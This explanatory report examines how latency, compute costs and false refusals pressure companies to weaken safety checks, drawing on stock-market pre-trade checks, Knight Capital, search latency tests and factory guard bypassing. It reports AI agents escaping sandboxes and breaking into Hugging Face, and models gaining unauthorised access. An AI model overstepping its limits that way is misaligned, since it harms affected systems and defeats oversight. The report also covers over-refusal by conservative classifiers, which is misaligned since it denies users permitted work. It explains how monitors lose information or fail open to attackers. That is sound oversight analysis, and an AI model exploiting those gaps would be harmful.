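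A-Team Insight dates the first products for running pre-trade checks on the chips to the late 2000s, before the rule. Naked access was popular at the same time, so having a faster check available apparently wasn't enough to persuade traders to accept one.

*Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studied the last part of the rule to take effect, in November 2011, which made brokers check orders against credit and capital limits. The new checks did slow orders down, and they drove some strategies that depended on speed out of the market, as the objectors had predicted.

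But liquidity improved and trading costs fell, the opposite of what both the objectors and the SEC had expected. In the earlier example, the firm offering shares at $20.01 now has a better chance of changing its price before a faster trader takes advantage of it. The firm loses less money to such trades, so it can offer everyone better prices. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the whole benefit went to the investors who traded at those prices. Slowing trades down was therefore useful in itself, because some of the speed of naked access had let fast traders profit at other people's expense.

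### Pressure after the rule

Theo Hildyard, a product manager at the software company Progress, doubted in the Markets Media article that checks could be truly effective if firms kept trying to make them as quick, and therefore as simple, as possible.

Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago found some support for this in interviews with more than 30 people and firms in the industry. According to their paper, *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer pre-trade checks to some strategies than to others, and said they did so to reduce latency. Some brokers advertised how quickly they could check an order. Others relied entirely on the exchange's checks, which didn't always stop mistaken orders.

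The interviews also covered futures trading, where the SEC's rule doesn't apply, so these firms were not necessarily breaking it. Every exchange and two-thirds of the trading firms interviewed had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm. One firm added more checks after its first incident, then had a second because the repair had introduced a new bug.

Checks that the exchange runs avoid part of this problem because they delay every order on that exchange equally, and no broker can attract customers by skipping them. Partly for this reason, several firms had asked the SEC to put exchanges in charge of the checks. The SEC let brokers use exchanges' checks but kept the brokers responsible.

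### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed stocks. On 1 August 2012, more than a year after the rule's first deadline, it lost over $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong.

Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again.

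In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing it, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, that server ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a counter to stop it. Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, at about 1,500 a second.

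Knight had pre-trade checks, but they ran before orders reached the router. The 212 orders were legitimate, so those checks did not stop them. Knight had no adequate check on what came out of the router, such as one that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. An AI agent has a similar gap if its operator checks only the prompt and the final reply.

The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. If they built up at a steady rate, the account would have passed its limit in about a second.

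Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, sent no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing but had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

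The annual review and certification didn't help either. Knight's staff had listed the existing checks and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a statement that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, rather than certifying that it complied. The SEC accepted that this wording was a drafting error.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings. Its own loss was about 38 times as large, so it already had a much stronger reason than the penalty to want working checks. The case is better evidence that a company can overlook a gap in its checks, even when the law requires them and its own money is at risk, than that companies leave out checks for speed, because the SEC did not find that Knight had left out the later check for that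 reason.

### Whether a similar rule would suit AI services

Several features made the market access rule workable, and AI services share them only in part.

Every order to a US stock exchange has to go through a registered broker, so the SEC could cover the whole market by regulating about 1,375 firms. AI companies control access in the same way when they offer their models only through their own servers or a cloud provider's, and far fewer companies build the most capable models. But anyone can download open models, including many of Alibaba's Qwen models, and run them without a guard.

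The SEC already had authority over brokers and could inspect their records, while AI developers' legal duties are newer and vary from place to place. The Chicago Fed warned in 2010 that strict trading limits in one country might drive firms to another. But a firm that wants to trade on a US exchange still has to use a US-regulated broker, whereas an AI user can often switch to a foreign service in minutes.

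It is fairly easy to establish whether an order was checked and whether it exceeded a limit, but much harder to tell whether the limits were good enough, since the rule requires only that checks be "reasonably designed". In *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity*, Bashur and Eckert (2021) complained that brokers had to piece together the rule's meaning from enforcement cases, which had led to about $80 million in fines. FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, still lists inadequate pre-trade limits among the problems on its guidance page, *Market Access Rule*.

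The problem would be worse for AI because a guard model has to judge what a request means, whereas a pre-trade check can use an order's price and size. An operator could run a guard on every prompt and set its threshold so high that it blocked almost nothing. A regulator would have to test which attacks the guard catches, and repeat the tests as attackers changed their methods.

AI checks are also harder to make fast than trading checks. A chip can compare an order with a few limits almost instantly, whereas a guard model has to process every token of a request. Activation probes come much closer to the speed of a trading check, but the cascades at Anthropic and Google still need a language model for doubtful cases.

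## How performance pressure reaches AI companies, customers and users

Stockbrokers dropped their pre-trade checks mainly because their customers wanted speed. Slow answers can drive users away from an AI company too, but its safety checks also use expensive computing power, block harmless work and sometimes delay research or a product launch.

### Response time

Some of the best public evidence on how people react to small delays comes from web search. *Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) describes tests in which Google slowed its results pages for some users and compared those users with a control group.

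| Where Google added the delay | Delay | Length of test | Change in daily searches per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sending anything | 50 ms | 4 weeks | None listed |
| Before sending anything | 100 ms | 4 weeks | −0.20% |
| After the page header | 200 ms | 6 weeks | −0.29% |
| After the page header | 400 ms | 6 weeks | −0.59% |
| After the advertisements | 200 ms | 4 weeks | −0.30% |

Among users with the 400-millisecond delay, the drop in searches grew from 0.44% in the first three weeks to 0.74% in the next three. After Google removed the delay, these users still searched 0.21% less than the control group over the following five weeks.

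Microsoft ran a similar test on its search engine, Bing, with a much longer delay. Two extra seconds cut queries per user by 1.8% and revenue per user by 4.3%, according to *The Cost of Latency*.

If a chatbot's users responded to delay as Google's did, a 60-millisecond check that ran before the main model would reduce requests by somewhere between 0% and 0.2%. A guard that took 792 milliseconds to write out its reasoning would reduce use by roughly 0.7% if users responded as Bing's did, or 1.2% if they responded as Google's did. These are rough guesses, because people searching the web in 2009 expected a page almost immediately, while chatbot users often wait several seconds.

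In *Speed Matters* (2009), a blog post about the same tests, Brutlag encouraged designers to "think twice about adding a feature that hurts performance" if its benefit is unproven. This is sensible advice for most features, but it puts safety checks at a disadvantage, because a company can measure the delay in a few weeks, whereas the benefit may be that an attack never happens.

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT suggests that many chatbot users also prefer speed. When the company launched GPT-5 in 2025, it added a router that sent harder questions to a slower reasoning model. Four months later it withdrew the router for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, who now get the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default. The Decoder attributes the change to users' unwillingness to wait, sometimes for several minutes, and notes that OpenAI had already added an "Answer now" button that cuts the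 model's thinking short. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes it to cost. Both explanations may be right, since a model that reasons for longer uses more compute.

The router chose a model by how much thinking a question needed and was not a safety check. OpenAI described the December change as removing automatic switching "for reasoning". ChatGPT had a separate safety routing system, which could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a more careful model. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement about that system from the head of ChatGPT, who was responding to users' strong reactions. Removing the router shows that OpenAI will give up some quality for speed or cost, but it is only indirect evidence of what the company would do with a safety check.

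### Compute bills

An OpenAI spokesperson told The Register that the cost of the company's internal monitoring reflects internal research and that customers won't pay for it, The Next Web reported in August 2026. OpenAI doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030, so for now its investors are in effect paying.

Checks on customers' traffic reduce what the company earns from each sale. Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's "compute margin", the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, had reached 70% in October 2025. OpenAI was therefore spending about $30 to run those models for every $100 of revenue. A check that increased this cost by 1% would add 30 cents, and one that increased it by 20% would add $6 and cut the margin to 64%.

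In January 2024 the margin was about half as high, and running the models cost around $65 of every $100. The same 20% overhead would then have added $13. The checks become easier to afford as the cost of running a model falls relative to its price, although the margin excludes free users and the cost of training.

A check also uses the company's chips. If every chip is busy, the check takes capacity from an experiment or a paying customer, but if some chips would otherwise be idle, it costs little more than electricity.

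In August 2026, after OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure systems, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% within a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been allocated about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by about 2%. The restriction seems to have wasted little computing power, but researchers who wanted chips for Astra had to work on something else or wait.

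Companies don't necessarily use spare computing capacity for safety checks. In late October, OpenAI doubled the allowance for its Work and Codex tools on some of its expensive plans, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. This may mean that computing power had become less scarce, or that OpenAI was competing harder for those customers. In either case, it used the capacity to let customers use its models more.

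Saving compute can also weaken a safety check that stays switched on. Astra reportedly uses a method called recurrent depth, in which a model passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token. According to Fortune (2026), the method can considerably reduce the computing power each prompt needs, at a time when many businesses complain about the price of the best models. But part of the reasoning then never appears in words, so a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning has less information. OpenAI's monitors still work well on Astra in most of the company's tests, but a company that adopts such a method could lose much of a monitor's value without anybody deciding to remove it.

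### False refusals

Most users would not notice a 60-millisecond check, but they do notice refusals. The best-documented recent case is Anthropic's June 2026 launch of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned the model's safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

Suppose a service has a million sessions a day and its safeguards interrupt 5% of them, or 50,000. If one session in 1,000 involves something dangerous and the safeguards catch all of those, the other 49,000 interruptions, or 98%, affect people who did nothing wrong.

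Complaints began almost immediately. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes the model refusing trivial messages. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers also examine files, search results and the memory of earlier chats, which is one reason a harmless message can fail. A user may therefore not know which text caused the problem.

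Anthropic had also hidden one of the safeguards, which restricted help with developing advanced language models. The company apologised and made it visible. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff," and warned that users might see more false positives as the classifiers changed.

Two days after the complaints, Anthropic came under pressure to make the checks stricter. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and Anthropic considered finding them routine defensive work. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding and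 debugging. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with stricter checks than it had at launch.

The checks have since become more precise, but Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more often than those of the less capable Opus 5.

False refusals also affect how a model compares with its rivals. They dropped Fable 5 from second place to 94th on the graduate-level science test described in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. The effect was much smaller on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and 17.6% of those its safeguards sent to an older model, and its overall score was 22.0%. If every task counted equally, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them and lowered the score by less than a percentage point. A customer choosing a model for biology would have seen a far larger loss than one choosing for general office work.

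Some customers pay for refusals. Anthropic charges for requests blocked before the model has written anything if the block comes from its classifiers for biology, language model development or distillation (copying a model by training another on its outputs). It says this makes coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive, and that false positives are rarest in these categories. Researchers still pay when one of these classifiers blocks a harmless question by mistake.

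OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than the company ultimately wanted, and might interrupt long-running tasks or work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### Delays to research and releases

A missing or inadequate check can delay a company's most important project. In 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, which was the first time it had halted parts of its development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

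After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

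A few days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report arguing that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described in the report. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the two positions reversed the companies' usual roles, since Anthropic had been more publicly cautious.

Anthropic had a more plausible case for continuing than OpenAI did. OpenAI's agents had broken out of their sandboxes, its monitors had not covered all the relevant work, and Astra appeared close to a limit in the company's own rules. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, but only after somebody had accidentally given them internet access. That accident shows that an ordinary mistake can make a safeguard fail. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote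 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

By its own argument, Anthropic can't justify continuing without its checks, so it has a strong reason to keep them running. Pressure to release a model early generally seems more likely to produce a hasty check than no check at all. Anthropic avoided a delay with Fable 5 by broadly blocking biology questions. It accepted more false refusals as a result, and much of the inconvenience fell on users.

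Investors and staff may want different things from a company. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public that summer. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment. He also thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused.

### Who can relax a check

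The developer has the most control. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for the most capable models. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

In the framework, OpenAI also wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective.

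In the example of the two brokers, a broker whose rival had dropped its checks could do the same without telling anyone. OpenAI, by contrast, has promised to announce its decision, which would at least give critics and regulators a chance to object. But the least careful company can still influence everyone else's standards, and being "more protective" than a rival with no safeguards could require very little.

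The clause may not last. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Other companies may not have such a clause. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine developers have policies that set capability thresholds, but some of the policies differ substantially.

Business customers can often choose how a check affects their product. Azure and Bedrock customers can show text before the filter has finished checking it. Anthropic's API lets customers choose what happens after Fable's classifiers block a request, but does not let them turn the classifiers off. Unless a customer has set up a switch to another model, the API returns its usual success code with a note that the model stopped. A carelessly written program could treat this response as an answer.

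Some customers can get looser checks by proving who they are. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several models with more permissive biology safeguards, and OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced hacking abilities to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This reduces false refusals for people with a good reason to ask, and everyone else keeps the stricter check. The company has to verify each applicant, and someone who steals a verified account also gets the looser check.

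Individual users have less control over the checks than the settings may suggest. Fable users can turn off "Switch models when a message is flagged", but the classifiers keep running. With the setting off, a blocked request pauses the conversation until the user rewrites the request or sends it to a weaker model.

OpenAI gives users more say over Astra's misalignment monitor, which checks for unauthorised actions by the model itself. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action before continuing. Like an approval prompt, this leaves the decision to somebody who probably wants the task finished. When a program uses Astra through OpenAI's API, there is no user to review the action, so the task stops.

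### Whether a developer has removed a check for speed

No public record appears to show a developer of the most capable AI models switching off a runtime safety check mainly to reduce latency or cost, though a few cases come close.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running "with reduced safeguards". OpenAI had reduced them to test the models' hacking abilities fully, not to make the tests faster. The reason some of its training runs had no monitors is less clear. OpenAI says it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and does not mention cost, though a 20% overhead would have been an obvious reason to leave the rest unmonitored. In that case, however, the company had failed to extend a check rather than removed one.

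Recurrent depth is the closest match if the reports about Astra are accurate. However, OpenAI kept its monitors and has since extended them. By November it was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

The lack of a documented removal is weak evidence that none has happened. The public knows why Chrome dropped its online revocation check because an engineer wrote about it, and researchers could test the browser on their own computers. The gap in Knight Capital's checks became public because the SEC investigated. An AI company's checks run on its own servers, where outsiders can't see a classifier's threshold or a cascade's escalation rate, so the company could raise the threshold slightly or escalate fewer cases on busy days without outsiders being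 able to tell easily.

Users are unlikely to expose the removal of a safety check. They complained when Fable 5 refused harmless messages, and earlier in 2026 they complained about quiet changes to Claude Code that they said made it worse. But removing a check would make a product faster and less likely to refuse, so most users would see only an improvement. An attacker might notice that the check was gone, but would have good reason not to report it.

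Companies sometimes disclose gaps themselves, but it may take an incident to prompt them. OpenAI disclosed the gap in its monitoring in August, about a month after the Hugging Face breach.

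## Designs and incentives that keep checks running

Outsiders rarely notice when a safety check gets weaker, so a company that wants to keep its checks can't rely on complaints to protect them. It can make the checks harder to switch off or give people less reason to try. Lawmakers can also require the company to record and disclose changes to its checks.

### Defaults and the off switch

The simplest measure is to turn a check on for everyone and run it inside the service that delivers the model, so customers get it without writing any code. Microsoft does this for the OpenAI models it sells on Azure. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the filters rate violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high, and by default they block anything rated medium or high. Any customer can make them stricter, or loosen them to block only content rated high. Turning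 them off requires Microsoft's approval. Only "managed customers" may apply, and Microsoft isn't currently accepting new ones.

This takes the decision away from a developer with a deadline and gives it to a reviewer at Microsoft. Mohanty (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, mentions a "gating team" that judges each application by its intended use. In *Modified Content Filtering form rejected* (nonplasmic, 2025), a customer who found the filters too strict reports that Microsoft rejected their application. But Mohanty advised another customer to apply, to avoid false positives in a live product. Two forum threads can't show how often Microsoft approves applications, and Microsoft earns more when customers use its models more.

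Microsoft has a similar arrangement for Copilot Chat. Users can turn off harmful-content protection only if their administrator, who isn't the one waiting for an answer, has enabled that option.

Customers can still weaken Azure's checks without approval. Any customer can turn off the jailbreak filter, and the filter for malicious instructions hidden in documents is off by default. A developer can also specify a different filter configuration in a single request, overriding the one the company chose for the whole deployment. Other programs can then use a lax configuration that somebody made for one experiment.

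Agents add another gap. An agent normally inherits the settings of the model behind it, but any settings a developer gives the agent replace the model's completely. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, the new settings omit any check for violence in tool calls, so Azure doesn't scan the calls for it. The same documentation labels the setting that flags everything from low severity upwards "least restrictive" and the one that flags only the worst content "most restrictive". These labels are backwards, so a developer who trusted them could loosen a filter while trying to tighten it.

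Within an AI company, the equivalent rule would bar any team from switching off a monitor without the agreement of someone who isn't judged on launch dates or computing costs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists approval by several people among its controls on access to unreleased model weights, but has no such rule for switching off a monitor.

### Budgets reserved for safety

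A company can reserve a fixed share of its computing power, or a fixed number of milliseconds per request, for safety checks. The team that runs them then doesn't have to defend each check whenever chips are scarce. Uber's 100-millisecond limit partly serves this purpose, because it restricts the guard model but is also a delay that other engineers have already agreed to.

No leading AI developer appears to have published the share of compute it reserves for safety checks. OpenAI reported an overhead of roughly 20% for internal monitoring but hasn't described this as a budget.

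A budget also limits how much the checks can cover. If B is the budget as a share of the main model's compute, the cascade formula gives the largest share of traffic that the second stage can read:

largest p = (B − c1) ÷ c2

Suppose the budget for safety checks is 5% of the main model's compute. The first stage is a probe that uses almost no compute, and the second stage uses half as much compute as the main model, so it can read 10% of traffic. On a normal day the probe flags 8%, and the second stage can check all of it. If an attack raises that to 20%, half of the flagged traffic gets no second check when it is needed most. The operator should decide beforehand whether to exceed the budget during an attack or hold back whatever it can't review.

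Time limits have a similar effect on quality. Uber's limit helped rule out a guard that stopped more attacks than the one it deployed.

Apple has for years set a fixed limit on the memory that a runtime check in its own software may use. *GWP-ASan* (Serebryany, Denton and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of tools that look for memory errors while customers use a program. Apple's version may use 2 MiB of memory per process, or 8 MiB on a Mac. It protects an average of half a process per device, so many devices have no protected process at any given moment. But the limit kept the overhead low enough to run the tool on customers' devices, and it has found an average of 2.1 new bugs a day since April 2021.

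A check with limited resources can cover more if it avoids repeating itself. A memory-safety checker in the Linux kernel, for example, has a fixed pool of memory. Once the pool is 75% full, the checker skips a new piece of memory if it is already guarding one that the same code requested. A monitor of AI agents could likewise skip repeats of a familiar alert and review new ones instead.

Reserving a budget also lets the team review more traffic when a check becomes more efficient. If engineers halve the compute that the second stage needs, the team in the example can review 20% of traffic instead of 10%. Without a reserved budget, the company would probably use the freed compute elsewhere.

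### Full checks on a random sample

An operator that can't run a thorough check on everything can run it on a random sample. If a reviewer uses as much compute per item as the main model, reviewing all traffic adds 100% to compute use, and reviewing one item in 100 adds 1%.

Let s be the chance that the operator samples any one item. The chance of missing k separate events is (1 − s) multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of catching at least one is

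1 − (1 − s)^k

| Number of events (k) | Chance of catching at least one, s = 1% | Chance of catching at least one, s = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Suppose a coding agent sometimes misreads a request to tidy a folder and deletes a file it should have kept. If the operator checks a 1% sample of the agent's actions, they will on average discover the fault at the hundredth deletion. That is too late to help the first 99 users, but the operator can then fix the fault for everyone else. If the agent takes a catastrophic action only once, the operator has a 99% chance of missing it.

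The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every event it sees. If it recognises only half, the effective rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of catching at least one of 300 events falls from 95% to 78%. The formula also assumes that the operator samples each event separately. If it samples whole tasks and the agent makes all 300 mistakes in one task, the chance of catching any of them is 1%.

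The GWP-ASan tools show how well sampling can work on a large scale. They look mainly for two errors in C and C++ programs: reading or writing outside a piece of memory, and using memory after the program has released it. Electric Fence, a debugging tool from 1987, could already find both. It puts each piece of memory next to an inaccessible area and makes the memory itself inaccessible after release, so a wrong access crashes the program immediately. But it can use 100 times as much memory and slow a program by a similar factor, so developers could use it only in small tests.

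GWP-ASan does the same for a tiny random share of the memory a program requests. Google couldn't detect any effect on the performance of its servers. Its engineers fixed more than 300 of the bugs the tool found there in 2019 and more than 550 in 2023. In Chrome, the tool led to 271 bug reports by June 2023, and Google judged that attackers could possibly exploit 176 of the bugs.

Sampling works because so many people run the software. Android switches the tool on in one of every 128 process launches. If it then guarded one piece of memory in 1,000, it would have a 1 in 128,000 chance of catching any single occurrence of a bug. A bug that occurred a million times across all phones would still have a 99.96% chance of being reported at least once, but one that occurred 1,000 times would have only a 0.8% chance.

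About half of the bugs the tools detected appeared only once, which suggests that the tools missed many rarer ones. Serebryany and colleagues therefore warn that GWP-ASan is "not a security mitigation". An attacker targeting a single phone would almost certainly use memory that the tool isn't guarding.

The tool has probably lasted partly because it is built into the software that allocates memory, so application developers don't have to add anything. On Google's servers, it reuses an existing sampling step and adds no instructions to the most common path, so removing it would save almost nothing. Its placement also limits its coverage. Apple's version doesn't cover other companies' apps or programs that manage their own memory.

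An AI company can use random samples to audit the checks that use less compute. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations that a cascade's first stage let through and find nothing harmful, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such conversations are harmful. A rise in the share that are harmful could reveal that somebody had loosened the threshold. For harms as rare as one conversation in a million, though, reviewers would have to read about three million conversations to get the same assurance.

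### When a check gives no answer

Any safety check will sometimes crash or take too long. If a check returns no result for 0.1% of requests on a service that handles a million a day, then 1,000 requests a day either go through unchecked (failing open) or return an error message to the user (failing closed).

When a system fails open, an attacker can get an unchecked answer by overloading the guard or writing a prompt long enough to make it time out. Similarly, an attacker on the network could defeat a browser's online revocation check by blocking it.

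Failing closed lets an attacker take down the whole service by taking down the guard. It also makes ordinary faults more disruptive. If each of three independent checks is unavailable 0.1% of the time, at least one is unavailable for about 26 hours a year. After a long outage, engineers have a strong reason to remove the check responsible or make it fail open. A company that wants its checks to fail closed therefore has to pay for spare servers.

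Azure's filter fails open, so customers' products keep running on unfiltered text when the filter doesn't run. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* advises developers to check for the error message that shows this has happened. Developers can make the service fail closed by holding each answer until it is complete and discarding it if the message appears, but those who don't check will unknowingly pass on unfiltered text.

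When a safety check fails, a fallback can avoid both shutting down the whole service and running it unchecked. In Anthropic's production-grade cascade, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. If that classifier went down, an operator with a similar system could refuse the escalated traffic and keep serving the rest. That would be far too many refusals for a normal day, but much better than either alternative. An agent could keep reading files while the check was down and wait for it to recover before changing anything.

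An operator also has to decide what happens when a check finds a problem. In Android's own system processes, GWP-ASan crashes the program when it finds an error. For other developers' apps, which have had the tool on by default since Android 14, Google chose a "recoverable" mode that reports the error, switches the tool off and lets the faulty access go ahead. Many apps contain such errors, and Google didn't want an Android update to make them crash. The app would have made the same faulty access without the tool, so its users lose nothing and its developer gets a bug report. This is a good compromise for a tool meant to find bugs, but a check on an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, has to stop the action to be of any use.

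### Why workers defeat machine guards

Factories have dealt with unpopular checks for much longer than AI companies have. Many machines have a movable guard with an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when somebody opens the guard. Workers sometimes remove the guard or bypass the switch to keep the machine running.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues questioned about 1,000 safety experts in Germany and investigated about 200 machines for *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006). They found that workers permanently or temporarily bypassed about 37% of protective devices on metalworking machines, according to *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020). Half of the machines with bypassed devices had a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements. People may therefore turn off a check that is on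 by default if it gets in the way of their work.

The German accident insurers' association, DGUV, surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them safety professionals. On average they estimated that 27.2% of machines had defeated safeguards, 10% permanently and 17.2% only for certain tasks (DGUV, *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*). In woodworking and metalworking the figure was 39.6%. The 37% from 2006 counts devices instead of machines, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they show little sign of improvement in that industry.

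Workers were much more likely to defeat safeguards that obstructed them. About 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when somebody reaches through a beam. DGUV explains that workers generally find these devices less of a hindrance.

The task mattered too. Respondents most often named troubleshooting (63%), set-up (52%) and repair (51%), tasks in which a worker may need to watch the machine move with the guard open. If the manufacturer hasn't provided a safe way to do that, defeating the guard may be the only way to finish the job.

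Managers' attitudes also seem to make a difference:

| | Managers tolerate defeating | Managers don't tolerate it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with defeated safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with permanently defeated safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Accident rate | 36.8% | 17.9% |

These are estimates from people who chose to answer a survey, which DGUV advertised partly on social media. The comparison also doesn't prove that tolerance caused the accidents, because managers may be more tolerant where the guards are badly designed. But even among the stricter companies, workers had defeated safeguards on more than a fifth of machines, so forbidding this isn't enough.

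ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks, is meant to remove the motive for defeating them. Its third edition (ISO, 2024) includes guidance on making interlocks harder to defeat. A draft (ISO, 2021) has a clause titled "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat interlocking devices". DGUV's web application *MaSeM* uses an assessment method from the standard. The user considers what a worker would gain by defeating the device, and a large gain is a warning that the design needs to change.

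How much the method helps is less clear. In the 2020 study, five safety practitioners applied a related tool to 18 machines and 37 activities in Quebec. Their overall satisfaction with the tool was 82%, but that figure doesn't measure whether workers later bypassed fewer guards.

AI companies could assess their own checks similarly, by listing the tasks people do and identifying where each check interferes. Claude Code's permission prompts would have done badly, because users approved almost all of them and they interrupted nearly every task. Auto mode reduced the motive to skip the checks by interrupting people less often. Verified access likewise reduces that motive for biologists whose work the standard classifiers would block.

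Some AI tests also resemble the tasks for which factory workers most often defeat guards. OpenAI had reduced its agents' safeguards to test their full hacking abilities when the agents broke into Hugging Face. A test like that may need weaker refusals, just as a mechanic may need an open guard, but it doesn't need weaker monitoring. A test mode could relax refusals while keeping the monitor and network limits on, then restore the normal settings automatically when the test ended.

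Less obstructive checks can also be weaker ones, as auto mode's exemption for edits to project files shows.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice or by other methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

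In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), companies that sign commit to writing a safety framework, following it and continuously assessing the risks from their models. Several of the commitments would make it harder to drop a safeguard quietly:

- For every update to the framework, the company must record what it changed, why and when. It must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update.
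- The company must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework is no longer adequate. One example in the Code is a safeguard that has become "materially less effective".
- Each assessment must list any cases in which the company didn't follow its framework, with the reasons.

The Code's preamble also says that information about the events leading to a serious incident may be lost or overwritten before the company notices the incident, so companies need to start tracking it beforehand. A monitor that runs all the time is one way to do this.

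None of these commitments sets a minimum budget or coverage for runtime checks. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, summarises one commitment as giving the people responsible for systemic risks "appropriate resources", which leaves a company a lot of discretion. The preamble encourages companies to find more efficient safeguards, provided they can demonstrate equal or better safety. A company could use that to justify replacing an expensive guard model with a probe cascade, but not removing the guard just to save money.

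The EU's rules for these models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The European Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

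The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent incidents. It wants to know how the companies changed their safety practices afterwards and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If the companies answer the second question well, the Commission may learn that a check is weakening before it fails.

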